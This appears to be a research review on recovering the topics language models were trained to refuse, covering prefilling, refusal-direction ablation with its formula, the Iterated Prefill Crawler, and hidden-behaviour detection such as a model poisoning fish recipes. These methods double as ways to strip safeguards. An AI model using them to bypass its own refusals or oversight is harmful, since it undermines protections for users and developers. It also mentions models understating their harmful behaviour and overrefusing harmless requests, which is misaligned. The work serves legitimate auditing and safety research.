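# Automated discovery of topics a language model was trained to refuse

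## What a hidden refusal list is and why it is hard to find

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, refuse some requests. Many refusals are easy to predict. For example, models usually refuse to help with fraud or with making explosives. Some models also refuse questions on particular subjects, whatever the person asking wants to do with the answer, and developers rarely publish a list of those subjects. Since early 2025, several research groups have tried to recover this list automatically from the model itself. Most of their evidence concerns political censorship in Chinese developers' open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect.

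DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is one example. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. When early users asked it about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, it apologized and offered to "chat about math, coding, and logic problems instead". Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, started the model's reasoning with the words "I know this" and let it continue. It then described students and workers demanding free speech and an end to corruption, the declaration of martial law, the use of troops, casualties estimated in the thousands, and the censorship that followed.

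The three added words carry no facts about 1989, so the facts came from the model's own parameters. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion from different evidence in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often produced falsehoods about Tiananmen or the Falun Gong movement, but they sometimes answered correctly without any intervention, which a model without the knowledge could do only by luck. Training had added a habit of not giving the answer.

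In this report, a refusal is a reply that declines the request, with or without a reason. A topic restriction is a learned tendency to refuse or distort answers on a subject whatever the user's purpose, while a harm refusal declines a request that could help someone cause harm. Much of the later work used not DeepSeek-R1 itself but DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama model retrained to imitate it. Casademunt and colleagues dropped the 70B model from their tests because it produced falsehoods much less often than DeepSeek-R1 did.

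### How post-training teaches refusals

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. It acquires most of its refusals in post-training, the later training that shapes how it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two steps of post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model prompts with the responses its developers want and adjusts its parameters to make those responses more likely. If some examples pair a question about explosives with an apology, the model becomes more likely to apologise when asked similar questions. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rated responses more likely. DeepSeek built one such scoring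 system, for safety, from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines".

Instead of explicit rules, these two steps give the model examples and scores, and what it refuses depends on how it generalises from them. The list of topics it refuses can therefore differ from the list the developers had in mind.

The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its model Tulu-3, so outsiders can read the developers' list of topics to refuse. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) counts 36 topics in 10 categories in Tulu-3's safety data. They include fraud and hate speech, but also requests to describe a dream or share a preference, and questions too vague to answer. The corresponding data for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama remain largely undocumented.

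### Why open weights and fixed tests do not supply the list

A download of DeepSeek-R1-70B consists of about 70 billion numbers, none of which is labeled with a topic. A restriction on a topic appears only when someone runs the model on a prompt that triggers it.

Developers in China have reason to keep written lists of what their models should refuse, because a national standard for generative AI services took effect there in November 2025. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the standard's reference methods call for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. They also call for at least 500 questions that it should answer, some of them about China's political system and history. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the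 Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* notes that the keyword lists are not public. Even a published list would not show exactly what a model was trained to refuse, because the standard also has providers use keywords to screen user input outside the model. Some entries may have had no effect on the model's parameters, and the model may also have learned refusals that match no entry.

Testers usually check for censorship with a fixed test set, a collection of prompts they write or gather in advance. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and found signs of suppression when they compared its reasoning with its final answers. Casademunt and colleagues had another model write 80 questions on each of 12 well-known sensitive topics, then kept the 100 questions on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate.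 Test sets like these can measure behaviour very well on the topics they cover, but they give no information about topics the tester left out.

Rager and colleagues give a commercial example of fixed benchmarks missing refusals, but it is weak evidence. Perplexity, a search company, retrained a DeepSeek-R1 model to remove its censorship and found none left on a fixed benchmark. Rager and colleagues then found many refusals on Chinese politics, but in a compressed 8-bit copy, whereas Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model. The compressed copy refused even to explain Tiananmen Square, which any test set on the subject would include, so Perplexity's questions may have been good enough and its mistake was testing the wrong copy. A better argument against fixed sets is that a set covering twelve topics can't detect refusals on a thirteenth.

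### What counts as a refused topic

Rager and colleagues introduced the term "refusal discovery" for the task of identifying the full set of topics that a model refuses to discuss. If p(t) is the share of varied prompts about a topic t that the model refuses, the refusal list is every topic for which p(t) reaches some threshold. A tester can only estimate p(t) from a sample of prompts, and must also choose the threshold, the prompts and how to divide subjects into topics.

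Rager and colleagues generate six requests about each candidate topic and list the topic if the model refuses at least three. If a model would refuse 60% of all possible requests about a topic, and the six requests are independent, the topic makes the list 82% of the time. Requiring five refusals would lower that to 23%. At the original threshold, a topic with a true refusal rate of 40% should stay off the list, but it still gets on in 46% of runs.

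Wording matters at least as much. In an early version of their test, Rager and colleagues inserted each candidate topic into a simple template such as "What do you think of [topic]?" This caught refusals about fraud and misinformation but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as a question too incomplete to answer, because the category's name looks harmless by itself. They fixed this by first generating realistic requests and then running them.

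Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, shows that a small sample can be badly misleading. He screened 46 models and got usable data from 38. For each of the 38, he measured how much more often the model censored prompts about China than matched prompts about comparable events elsewhere. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 had a gap of 88 percentage points with 8 prompts but 9 with 32. Baidu's ERNIE moved the other way, from minus 50 to plus 74. The prompt's language also matters. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 English prompts accurately and in detail but refused questions in Chinese on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, so an English-only search would have missed these refusals.

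Two testers could report different numbers of forbidden topics for the same model and both be right, because they could divide the topics more or less finely. Rager and colleagues distinguish terms, the raw phrases their search collects, from topics, which are clusters of terms with the same meaning. They first tried to merge duplicates using a numerical measure of similarity, but no single cut-off worked, so they had a language model do the final grouping and instructed it to go down to the level of "individual dates, events, or laws". How broad a topic is also affects whether it meets the threshold for being listed. If a model answers nine in ten requests about modern Chinese history but refuses every request about June 1989, "Modern Chinese history" stays off the list at any reasonable threshold, while "Tiananmen Square, 1989" goes on it.

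### Prefilling

The Tiananmen example uses prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply or reasoning and letting the model continue. Prefilling works because a language model generates one token at a time, each conditioned on all the text so far, including text someone else wrote. A refusal usually appears in the opening words, so a reply that begins another way is less likely to become one. Attackers used prefilling before auditors did, to get harmful instructions from models with safety training. With a reasoning model, the auditor can insert the words just after the marker that opens the reasoning.

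Auditors use prefilling to recover withheld facts and to get the refusal list itself. When Casademunt and colleagues tried it on 90 questions about censored subjects, the models refused less and gave more true facts, though one of the two Qwen models also made more false statements. To get the list, Rager and Bau began DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with a sentence saying, in effect, that its fine-tuning forbade certain points, followed by the numeral 1. The model continued with the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang, among others. The same opening in Chinese produced a different and much broader list, beginning with any misconduct by the Chinese government.

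Rager and Bau warned that they did not yet understand the causal link between lists elicited by prefilling and the model's behaviour. Their caution is sound, because a model that has read about Chinese censorship could write a plausible list of censored subjects even if it discusses all of them freely. Each elicited item is a hypothesis that researchers must test by asking the model about the subject without the prefill. Prefilling is also not always available. In 2025 Anthropic's API allowed it, but Rager and colleagues point out on their project page that the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

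### Refusal as a direction inside the model

With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the computation between prompt and reply. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen3-8B each list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be thought of as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. To test whether it matters, they removed it from the activations at every layer, an operation known as ablation:

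x' = x − (x·r)r

Here x is an activation, and x·r, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far x extends along r.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that two refused prompts have activations (5, 5) and (5, 3), and two answered prompts have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For the refused prompt at (5, 5), x·r = 3 + 4 = 7, and ablation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For the answered prompt at (2, 1), x·r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The two activations are now identical, so later layers no longer have the difference that led the model to refuse one prompt and answer the other.

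In real models, ablating the direction sharply cut refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it back made models refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless prompts, which is nearly the same as comparing refused with answered prompts when a model refuses almost everything harmful. The two comparisons differ for political restrictions, because some models refuse harmless questions about 1989. Defining the comparison by outcome, as refused minus answered, suits this subject better, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses that definition.

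Later work also found that a single direction does not account for all refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts and found that many pointed well away from one another. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time on other kinds of requests, such as those that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

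Ablation can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Frank removed a political-sensitivity direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing questions on Chinese politics, but 39% of its responses named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. He concludes that in this model the direction also carries knowledge of the subject. He may be right, since removing a safety direction in the same way produced no wrong events. But some of the errors could come from how much he changed the activations. His formula multiplies the subtracted term by a strength between 2 and 20. A strength of 1 reduces the component along the direction r to zero, while a strength of 8, where refusals disappeared, makes it minus seven times its original size.

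None of this directly produces a list of refused topics, because computing r requires prompts that the model already refuses, and finding those prompts was the original problem.

### Three positions on how to proceed

Rager and colleagues argue that a model can be made to list the topics it refuses. Their method prefills the model's response so that it names forbidden topics, checks each one with ordinary requests, and uses the confirmed topics to prompt for more. It needs no training data or prior list, only a starting phrase as vague as "a sensitive topic". The method depends on the model being able to describe the topics it refuses as forbidden. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that a model may systematically refuse a topic without ever having generalised that the topic is off limits. In that case, prompting for forbidden topics may never reveal it.

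In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare the internal representations of two models and pick out features that only one of them has, so nobody has to guess the subject beforehand. One feature exclusive to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals over copyright, which they had not known to look for. This supports their method better than the pro-Beijing features they found in Chinese models, which they had expected from Rager and colleagues' earlier work. Most of the exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen before proper testing. A restriction that both models share would also be hard to find this way.

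Frank objects to counting refusals at all. Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 Chinese-language prompts on political subjects. The later Qwen3.5-4B refused none, so it looks less censored on a refusal count, but its answers got the maximum score for following the Communist Party's account of events. If developers are replacing refusals with slanted answers, which engage with the question but follow an approved narrative, a refusal list could become empty while the censorship remained. The evidence for such a trend is thin, because it comes from only four models from one company, scored by an AI judge, and refusals rose from one to four between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 before they fell. Even without a trend, a search that looks only for refusals would miss the censorship in a model that never refuses and always slants its answers.

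## Making the model name its own restrictions

The simplest way to find out what a model refuses is to ask it, but this works only if the model has usable information about its own refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) offers the best evidence that models have this information. Gondil gave four models 300 requests on ten subjects, including weapons, fraud and hate speech, with three wordings of each request. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then responded to it in a new conversation with no record of the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others.

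Training can apparently strengthen this ability. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour. These models made better predictions than other models trained on the same data. Since the other models could learn anything the data contained, the advantage suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

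Gondil's experiment has no such comparison, and much of the accuracy could come from knowing how AI assistants behave in general. Gondil graded the requests from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (clearly harmful) and reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. If the rate was zero at levels 1 and 2 and 100% at level 5, someone who knew nothing about the particular model could match Claude Sonnet 4's score of 93% by predicting refusal only at levels 4 and 5. That rule would be right on about 278 of the 300 requests.

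Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this kind of comparison. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, and the average of other models' answers about themselves reached 0.35. The models' predictions therefore reflected some general knowledge of how assistants behave, but almost none of how each model differed from the others. None of the nine evaluations measured which topics a model refuses, so these results don't contradict Gondil's, but they make the general-knowledge explanation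 more likely.

This is a serious problem for refusal discovery because the restrictions worth discovering are mostly the ones that set a model apart from others. Any assistant could guess that it refuses to help with fraud. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. If that bias extends to refusals, a model would probably report its refusal to help criminals more often than its refusal to discuss its developer's government.

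The tester can still use the model's self-reports as guesses about which topics it refuses, as long as they check each guess by asking about the topic without a prefill. Ruling out a wrong guess takes only a few prompts.

### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

Rager and colleagues automated this procedure in a program they call the Iterated Prefill Crawler. The name alludes to web crawlers, which search engines use to follow links from page to page. The program similarly uses each forbidden term it finds to find others.

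The crawl begins with a single phrase, "a sensitive topic", which the program asks the model to explain. The program also writes the start of the model's response, a sentence about remembering the full list of forbidden topics, and the model continues with the list. In an example on Rager and colleagues' project page, Llama-3.3-70B began with manipulation, graphic violence and self harm. The program keeps only the first ten terms, because longer lists tend to be repetitive. It can choose from 21 openings, of which four are for listing topics to avoid and most of the others are for listing kinds of request or conversation that need care.

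"Hate speech" was among the first ten terms, so it goes on to the next stage, which removes duplicates. The program translates any Chinese text into English, tidies the wording with some simple rules and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a phrase. Phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the program drops a new term if its embedding is too close to that of an existing term. To choose a threshold, Rager and colleagues labelled 154 pairs of terms by hand, half duplicates and half distinct, and measured how well different thresholds separated the two groups. No threshold worked well, because two unrelated phrases that are equally abstract can have closer embeddings than a general phrase and a specific example of it.

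At this stage, dropping a distinct term is a worse mistake than keeping a duplicate. If the program drops a term that was distinct, it may never test that restriction. Keeping two terms that mean the same thing only wastes some prompts, and the program can merge them later. A cautious auditor would therefore set the threshold to let some duplicates through.

Suppose the program keeps "hate speech" because it has collected nothing like it yet. It then tells the model, without a prefilled opening, to write six requests for assistance that involve hate speech. One might be for an explanation of how hate speech laws differ between countries, and another might be for insults about an ethnic group. The program gives these requests back to the model and counts refusals, including any refusal to write the requests. If the model refuses at least three times out of six, the program adds "hate speech"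 to the list.

Each term the program collects can also start a new round. The program picks one at random, such as "hate speech", and asks the model to explain it. It adds an opening as before and gets a new list, which might include racial slurs or Holocaust denial. Those terms go through the same stages. Rager and colleagues found that terms usually led to related terms, which is why a crawl can start from a vague phrase. They suggest that an auditor interested in one subject could steer the crawl by choosing the starting terms.

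After the crawl, a language model sorts the surviving terms into topics, in batches if there are more than 200. It might group "hate speech" with "discriminatory remarks". Nonsensical strings go into a separate cluster. The crawls of DeepSeek-R1-70B produced several such strings, including half-finished sentences and an apology for not having learned to answer the question.

### How reliable is a test with six requests?

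The three-out-of-six rule decides which terms count as refused, so it matters how often it gets them wrong. Let p be the probability that the model refuses a request about the term, and assume that the six results are independent. The term goes on the list unless the model refuses zero, one or two times, so

P(listed) = 1 − [(1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵ + 15p²(1 − p)⁴]

For a term the model refuses 20% of the time, the three parts of the bracket are 0.262, 0.393 and 0.246. They add up to 0.901, so the probability of listing the term is about 0.10. The same calculation gives about 0.66 for a term the model refuses half the time and 0.98 for one it refuses 80% of the time.

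The test is therefore unlikely to miss a strong restriction once the model has named it. If a crawl fails to find a topic that the model nearly always refuses, that is probably because the model never named it or the program discarded it as a duplicate.

False entries are a bigger concern, because a crawl tests many terms. If 300 of them have a true refusal rate of 20%, about 30 will get on the list by chance. Imperfect removal of duplicates makes this worse, since every surviving variant gets its own test. If a topic with a 20% refusal rate survives in five wordings, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass. Repeating the six-request test with new requests on only the listed terms, and keeping those that pass again, would reduce the 30 false entries to about three. A term with an 80% refusal rate would still pass both tests 97% of the time.

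The six requests about a term are probably less independent than assumed, because the same model writes them all and may write six versions of much the same thing. If all six always got the same response, the test would be no better than a single request, and a term with a 20% refusal rate would be listed 20% of the time.

The exact threshold can still matter, even though Gondil concludes that models are rarely undecided. Gondil found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but with three wordings of a request, the possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so almost no request could have fallen in that range. Even if models did treat nearly every request consistently, they could refuse some requests on a topic and answer others. For example, a model might always explain how miners use explosives but refuse to explain how to make them. Its refusal rate for "explosives"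 would then depend entirely on which requests it wrote.

### Ranking topics by sensitivity

A list of refused topics doesn't show which restrictions are strongest. To rank the topics, Rager and colleagues show the model two at a time and ask which of the two is more restricted, forbidden or taboo. A list of 200 topics has 19,900 possible pairs, so they compare only a random sample of them.

Counting how often each topic wins is the obvious way to turn these choices into a ranking, but the result depends heavily on which pairs are in the sample. A topic can do well simply because its opponents were mild. Rager and colleagues use Elo ratings instead, the system that chess players use. In the standard Elo formula, a topic with rating A has an expected score against a topic with rating B of

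E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

If the topic wins, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − E) and its opponent's falls by the same amount, where 32 is the step size Rager and colleagues chose. Suppose "gambling" has a rating of 1000 and "hate speech" has 1200. The expected score for "gambling" is 0.24, so it would gain about 24 points if the model ranked it as more forbidden. If "hate speech" won, as expected, it would gain only about 8.

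Rager and colleagues repeated the ranking with ten random samples of pairs and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With win counts, tau was 0.694, meaning that two rankings from different samples put about 85% of topic pairs in the same order. With Elo ratings, tau was 0.816, or about 91% of pairs. Some of the improvement came from giving every topic the same number of comparisons. Without that, tau for Elo was 0.767.

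Agreement between samples shows that the ranking is repeatable, but the ranking could still be wrong. A model that always picked the topic people generally find more shocking would also produce a repeatable ranking. The ranking is also a self-report and, unlike the list, does not go through a refusal test. Some evidence supports asking the model to choose between two items. When Blandfort and Pawar had models choose between two situations instead of estimating a rate directly, the correlation with actual behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22. That correlation is still too weak to treat the order of the topics as a measure of how strongly the model refuses them.

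### The test on Tulu-3

Rager and colleagues measured how much of a refusal list the crawler recovers by testing it on Tulu-3-8B, whose 36 refused topics are public. Tulu-3 does not write out its reasoning, so they placed the opening at the start of its reply. As a baseline, they asked the model plain questions such as "What won't you help with?"

| Kind of topic | In the training data | Found by the crawler | Found by plain questions |
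|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, privacy, misinformation and copyright | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Incomplete requests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Questions without a definite answer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 30 | 28 |

The crawler found 30 of the 36 known topics, a recall of 0.83. Plain questioning found 28, a recall of 0.78, which Rager and colleagues round down to 0.77. In their abstract, they report 31 topics for the crawler within a budget of 1,000 prompts, but 30 is probably right, since it matches both the table and the stated recall.

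Both methods missed the same six topics: requests that run into limits on style and length, questions that nobody can answer, and requests in which the user expresses curiosity, asks for recommendations, shares a challenge or asks the model to describe a dream. Only the crawler found subjective questions and requests for a form of output that the model cannot produce.

On this evidence, the crawler is hardly better than plain questioning. A difference of two topics is too small to show much, and plain questioning reached its total with fewer prompts. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that plain questioning is more efficient, and they justify the crawler mainly by its results on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found political restrictions that plain questioning missed.

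The 16 harm-related topics also reveal little about self-knowledge, because most people would expect a chatbot to refuse hate speech, fraud and privacy violations. A useful control would be to test Tulu-3 on candidate topics written by another model. If that found as many topics, the crawler would be working from general knowledge about assistants, as Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest. The remaining 20 topics are a harder test, because few people would guess that a model had learned to refuse requests to share a preference. The crawler found 14 of these, and plain questioning found 12.

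Rager and colleagues also developed parts of the method on the same model they used to measure it. For example, they dropped their early templates because these missed refusals that depend on the style of a request. "What do you think of incomplete requests?" is a complete request, so the model has no reason to refuse it. To trigger the refusal, the tester has to send something incomplete, such as "Translate this paragraph" with no paragraph attached. Switching to realistic requests raised recall, but they made the change because they knew which topics the test had missed. The openings that ask for kinds of request also suit Tulu-3 well, since more than half of its topics are kinds of request. An auditor who didn't know how a model was trained couldn't tell which topics a test had missed or which openings would suit the model, so 0.83 is probably optimistic for other models.

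The benchmark does not measure precision, the share of reported topics that are true restrictions. High recall is less impressive without it, because a program that listed every subject in an encyclopedia would have perfect recall. The refusal test removes some false topics, but the calculation above shows that it lets others through.

Precision is harder to define here than recall. Suppose the crawler reports that Tulu-3 refuses to give tax advice, which is not among the 36 topics. The entry could be a chance result from six requests, or Tulu-3 could really refuse tax advice because it generalised from other examples. The second case would be correct for an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves, but an error for one who wants to reconstruct the training data. Rager and colleagues accept that the crawler cannot tell whether developers intended a refusal. Testing a sample of the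 listed topics with many new requests would still be an easy way to measure precision in the behavioural sense.

The recall figure has a similar weakness because it counts topics in the training data, whether or not Tulu-3 learned to refuse them. If the model describes a dream when asked, the crawler was right to leave that topic out, but the benchmark still counts it as a miss.

### Where to put the opening

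With a reasoning model, the words that start the list can go in several places. Rager and colleagues compared five of them by checking which of 17 broad categories each one recovered. They name the model as DeepSeek-R1 in the text, but as R1-1776-70B, Perplexity's retrained version, in the caption of the results table. The results were uneven, as three of the categories show.

| Where the words go | Chinese territorial issues | Chinese historical events | National security |
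|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message, with no subject | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| At the end of the user's message, after a subject | Found | Found | Missed |
| At the start of the reply, before the reasoning | Missed | Found | Found |
| At the start of the reasoning | Found | Missed | Found |
| After the reasoning, at the start of the answer | Found | Found | Found |

Rager and colleagues placed the words at the start of the reasoning in their later crawls of reasoning models because that position recovered 16 of the 17 categories. It missed Chinese historical events, a significant gap because the method began with a question about Tiananmen Square. Placing the words after the reasoning did about as well overall and recovered that category, so the case for preferring the start is weak. Nobody outside the company knows the model's true list of restrictions, so the comparison can show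 that some positions find more than others, but not how much all five miss.

The results suggest that auditors should combine positions instead of looking for the best one, because every position that starts from a subject found something that another missed. Adding the sentence to the end of the user's message is also worth including because it leaves only the numeral 1 to write into the model's reply, so a version of it might work on commercial models that do not allow prefilling. In this comparison it recovered both Chinese categories in the table but missed others, such as gambling and privacy.

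### Training a model to describe itself

Better openings cannot help with a restriction that the model cannot describe. A more ambitious approach is to train the model to describe its own behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tests two ways of doing this on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour that appeared only under certain conditions, and the eighth had none. One of the seven added a poisonous ingredient to recipes, but only when the user asked for fish.

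Both methods add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to the model. An earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains one adapter on a collection of models with known hidden behaviours and then attaches it to new models. Depending on the behaviour, it gave the right description either every time or never. When it never gave the right description, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model did not have. An auditor could not have told from those reports that they were wrong, which is another reason to test every restriction a model names.

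Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate adapter for each model. As Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, they compute a direction that represents what the model learned, but they do so by comparing fine-tuning data with neutral prompts. They then ask the model general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how it responds, and prefill the start of its answer. Training adjusts the adapter so that the model's activations stay close to the learned direction while it completes the answer. The training also stops the model from acting out the behaviour, such as by replying in French instead of reporting that it sometimes switches to French. This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

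Its main drawback for refusal discovery is that it needs the model's fine-tuning data. Outsiders do not have this data for DeepSeek-R1, and can read it directly for Tulu-3. The method would be more useful to developers, who have the data and may want to know whether their model learned to refuse more than they intended. Kutsyk and Zieliński's results are encouraging for that purpose, because the reports could describe broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the training examples. But they tested behaviours such as changing language and giving false answers, and the method may not work as well for a refusal to discuss a topic.

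## What crawling found in models with undisclosed training

After testing the crawler on Tulu-3, Rager and colleagues crawled four models whose developers have not published what they trained the models to refuse. Llama-3.3-70B comes from Meta. DeepSeek-R1-70B is the same model after DeepSeek retrained it to imitate DeepSeek-R1. R1-1776-70B is another Llama variant, which Perplexity trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 but without the political censorship. Claude Haiku 3.5 is a commercial model from Anthropic, which they could crawl because its API allowed prefilling. As far as they knew, Anthropic had not trained it to reason before answering, so they instructed it to write reasoning between tags and placed the prefilled opening there.

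They sorted the refused topics into 35 broad categories. The main results were:

| Categories | DeepSeek-R1-70B | R1-1776-70B (8-bit) | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 common harms, such as fraud, weapons, harassment and self-harm | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Intellectual property; legal issues | Refused | Refused | None found | Refused |
| Drugs; academic dishonesty; workplace issues; environmental destruction | Refused | None found | None found | None found |
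| 10 China-related categories, such as human rights, censorship, Taiwan and Tibet | Refused | Refused | None found | None found |
| Protests; subversive content | Refused | None found | None found | None found |

"Refused" means that the crawl found at least one refused topic in the category, not that the model refuses everything in it. Rager and colleagues label the other cells as compliance, but "none found" is more accurate. They also asked DeepSeek-R1-70B plain questions, and in that test they label political categories as compliance even though the crawler found the same model refusing topics in them.

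The 13 shared categories reveal little about any one developer. The 12 China-related categories are more informative. DeepSeek-R1-70B was built from Llama-3.3-70B, and the crawl of Llama found no refusals in any of these 12, so the political refusals probably came from DeepSeek's further training. The same argument applies to drugs and academic dishonesty, which suggests that this training also made the model more cautious about some ordinary subjects.

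The DeepSeek-R1-70B result is the best evidence that the crawler is worth the extra effort. Rager and colleagues report that plain questions could not detect the model's China-related refusals, while the crawler reached them from a starting phrase that did not mention China. On Tulu-3, the crawler found only two more topics than plain questions did.

### The raw lists

The categories look much tidier than the terms grouped under them. Some of the first terms from DeepSeek-R1-70B are specific, such as "Chairman Xi Jinping" and "2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine". Others, such as "National leaders" and "Policy of the Government of China", are broad but usable. "Any possible problems" passed the refusal test even though it is too vague to test properly.

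Many terms were in Chinese, even in the crawl of Llama, and the machine translations could be badly wrong:

| Model | What the Chinese term means | Translation in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trojans, a kind of malicious software | "Horse" |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Carrying out cyberattacks or fraud | "I don't know", four times |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Rampant content | "What's going on here?" |
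| R1-1776-70B (8-bit) | Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong and, apparently, Xinjiang, cut off after its first character | Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong and New Zealand |

These mistakes can affect the search because the program checks for duplicates in English. It would compare "Horse" with the other terms on the list and could keep a second entry about Trojans because it looked new. The mistakes are less likely to affect the refusal test, since the program writes its instructions in Chinese when a term contains Chinese characters.

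Many of the terms on Llama's list include a refusal, as in "LGBTQ+: I can't provide any information or guidance on this topic." Similar sentences follow the entries for politics, race and religious conflict. The program includes the whole string when it asks Llama for requests on the topic, so the added sentence could itself cause the refusal that the test is supposed to detect. Cutting each term at the colon and running the test again would show which of these topics Llama refuses without the added sentence.

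### The R1-1776 case

Perplexity released the original R1 1776 on 18 February 2025. It promised "uncensored, unbiased, and factual information" in a launch post quoted in TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 subjects that DeepSeek-R1 censored and built a system to detect questions about them. They then gathered 40,000 user prompts in several languages and trained the model on factual responses. Perplexity's page for this version, *R1 1776*, gives its size as 671 billion parameters.

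Rager and colleagues crawled the smaller version, which has about 70 billion parameters. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 80.53 for "China Censorship", and Perplexity's version scored 0.2. On this evidence, the retraining had removed almost all of the censorship.

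The crawl of an 8-bit copy of the model found refusals in ten of the 12 China-related categories. The 16-bit version refused none of those ten. The raw terms included Falun Gong, human rights in Xinjiang and the fallen politician Bo Xilai. One was a criticism that the central government's neglect of local economies had caused uneven regional development.

Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship through Perplexity's own API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the production service ran the compressed version, while the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the launch.

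Compression could have brought the refusals back by erasing small changes that retraining made to the model's parameters. Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits. Storing it in 8 bits, a form of quantization, saves memory but rounds the parameter to one of at most 256 values. Suppose that the parameters lie between −1 and 1 and that the allowed values are 1/127 apart. If retraining changed a parameter from 0.300 to 0.303, both would round to 38/127, and the change would be lost. If enough of the changes that removed the censorship were this small, the compressed model would behave more like the one Perplexity started from.

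This explanation is plausible, but 8 bits is usually enough to avoid the problem. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models after "unlearning", which is training meant to make them forget particular material. The 8-bit copies behaved much like the full-precision models, but the forgotten material tended to return at 4 bits, where the steps between allowed values are far larger. Perplexity's retraining may have been unusually fragile, or the two copies may have differed in something besides precision. Testing both copies and a 4-bit one with identical software and prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

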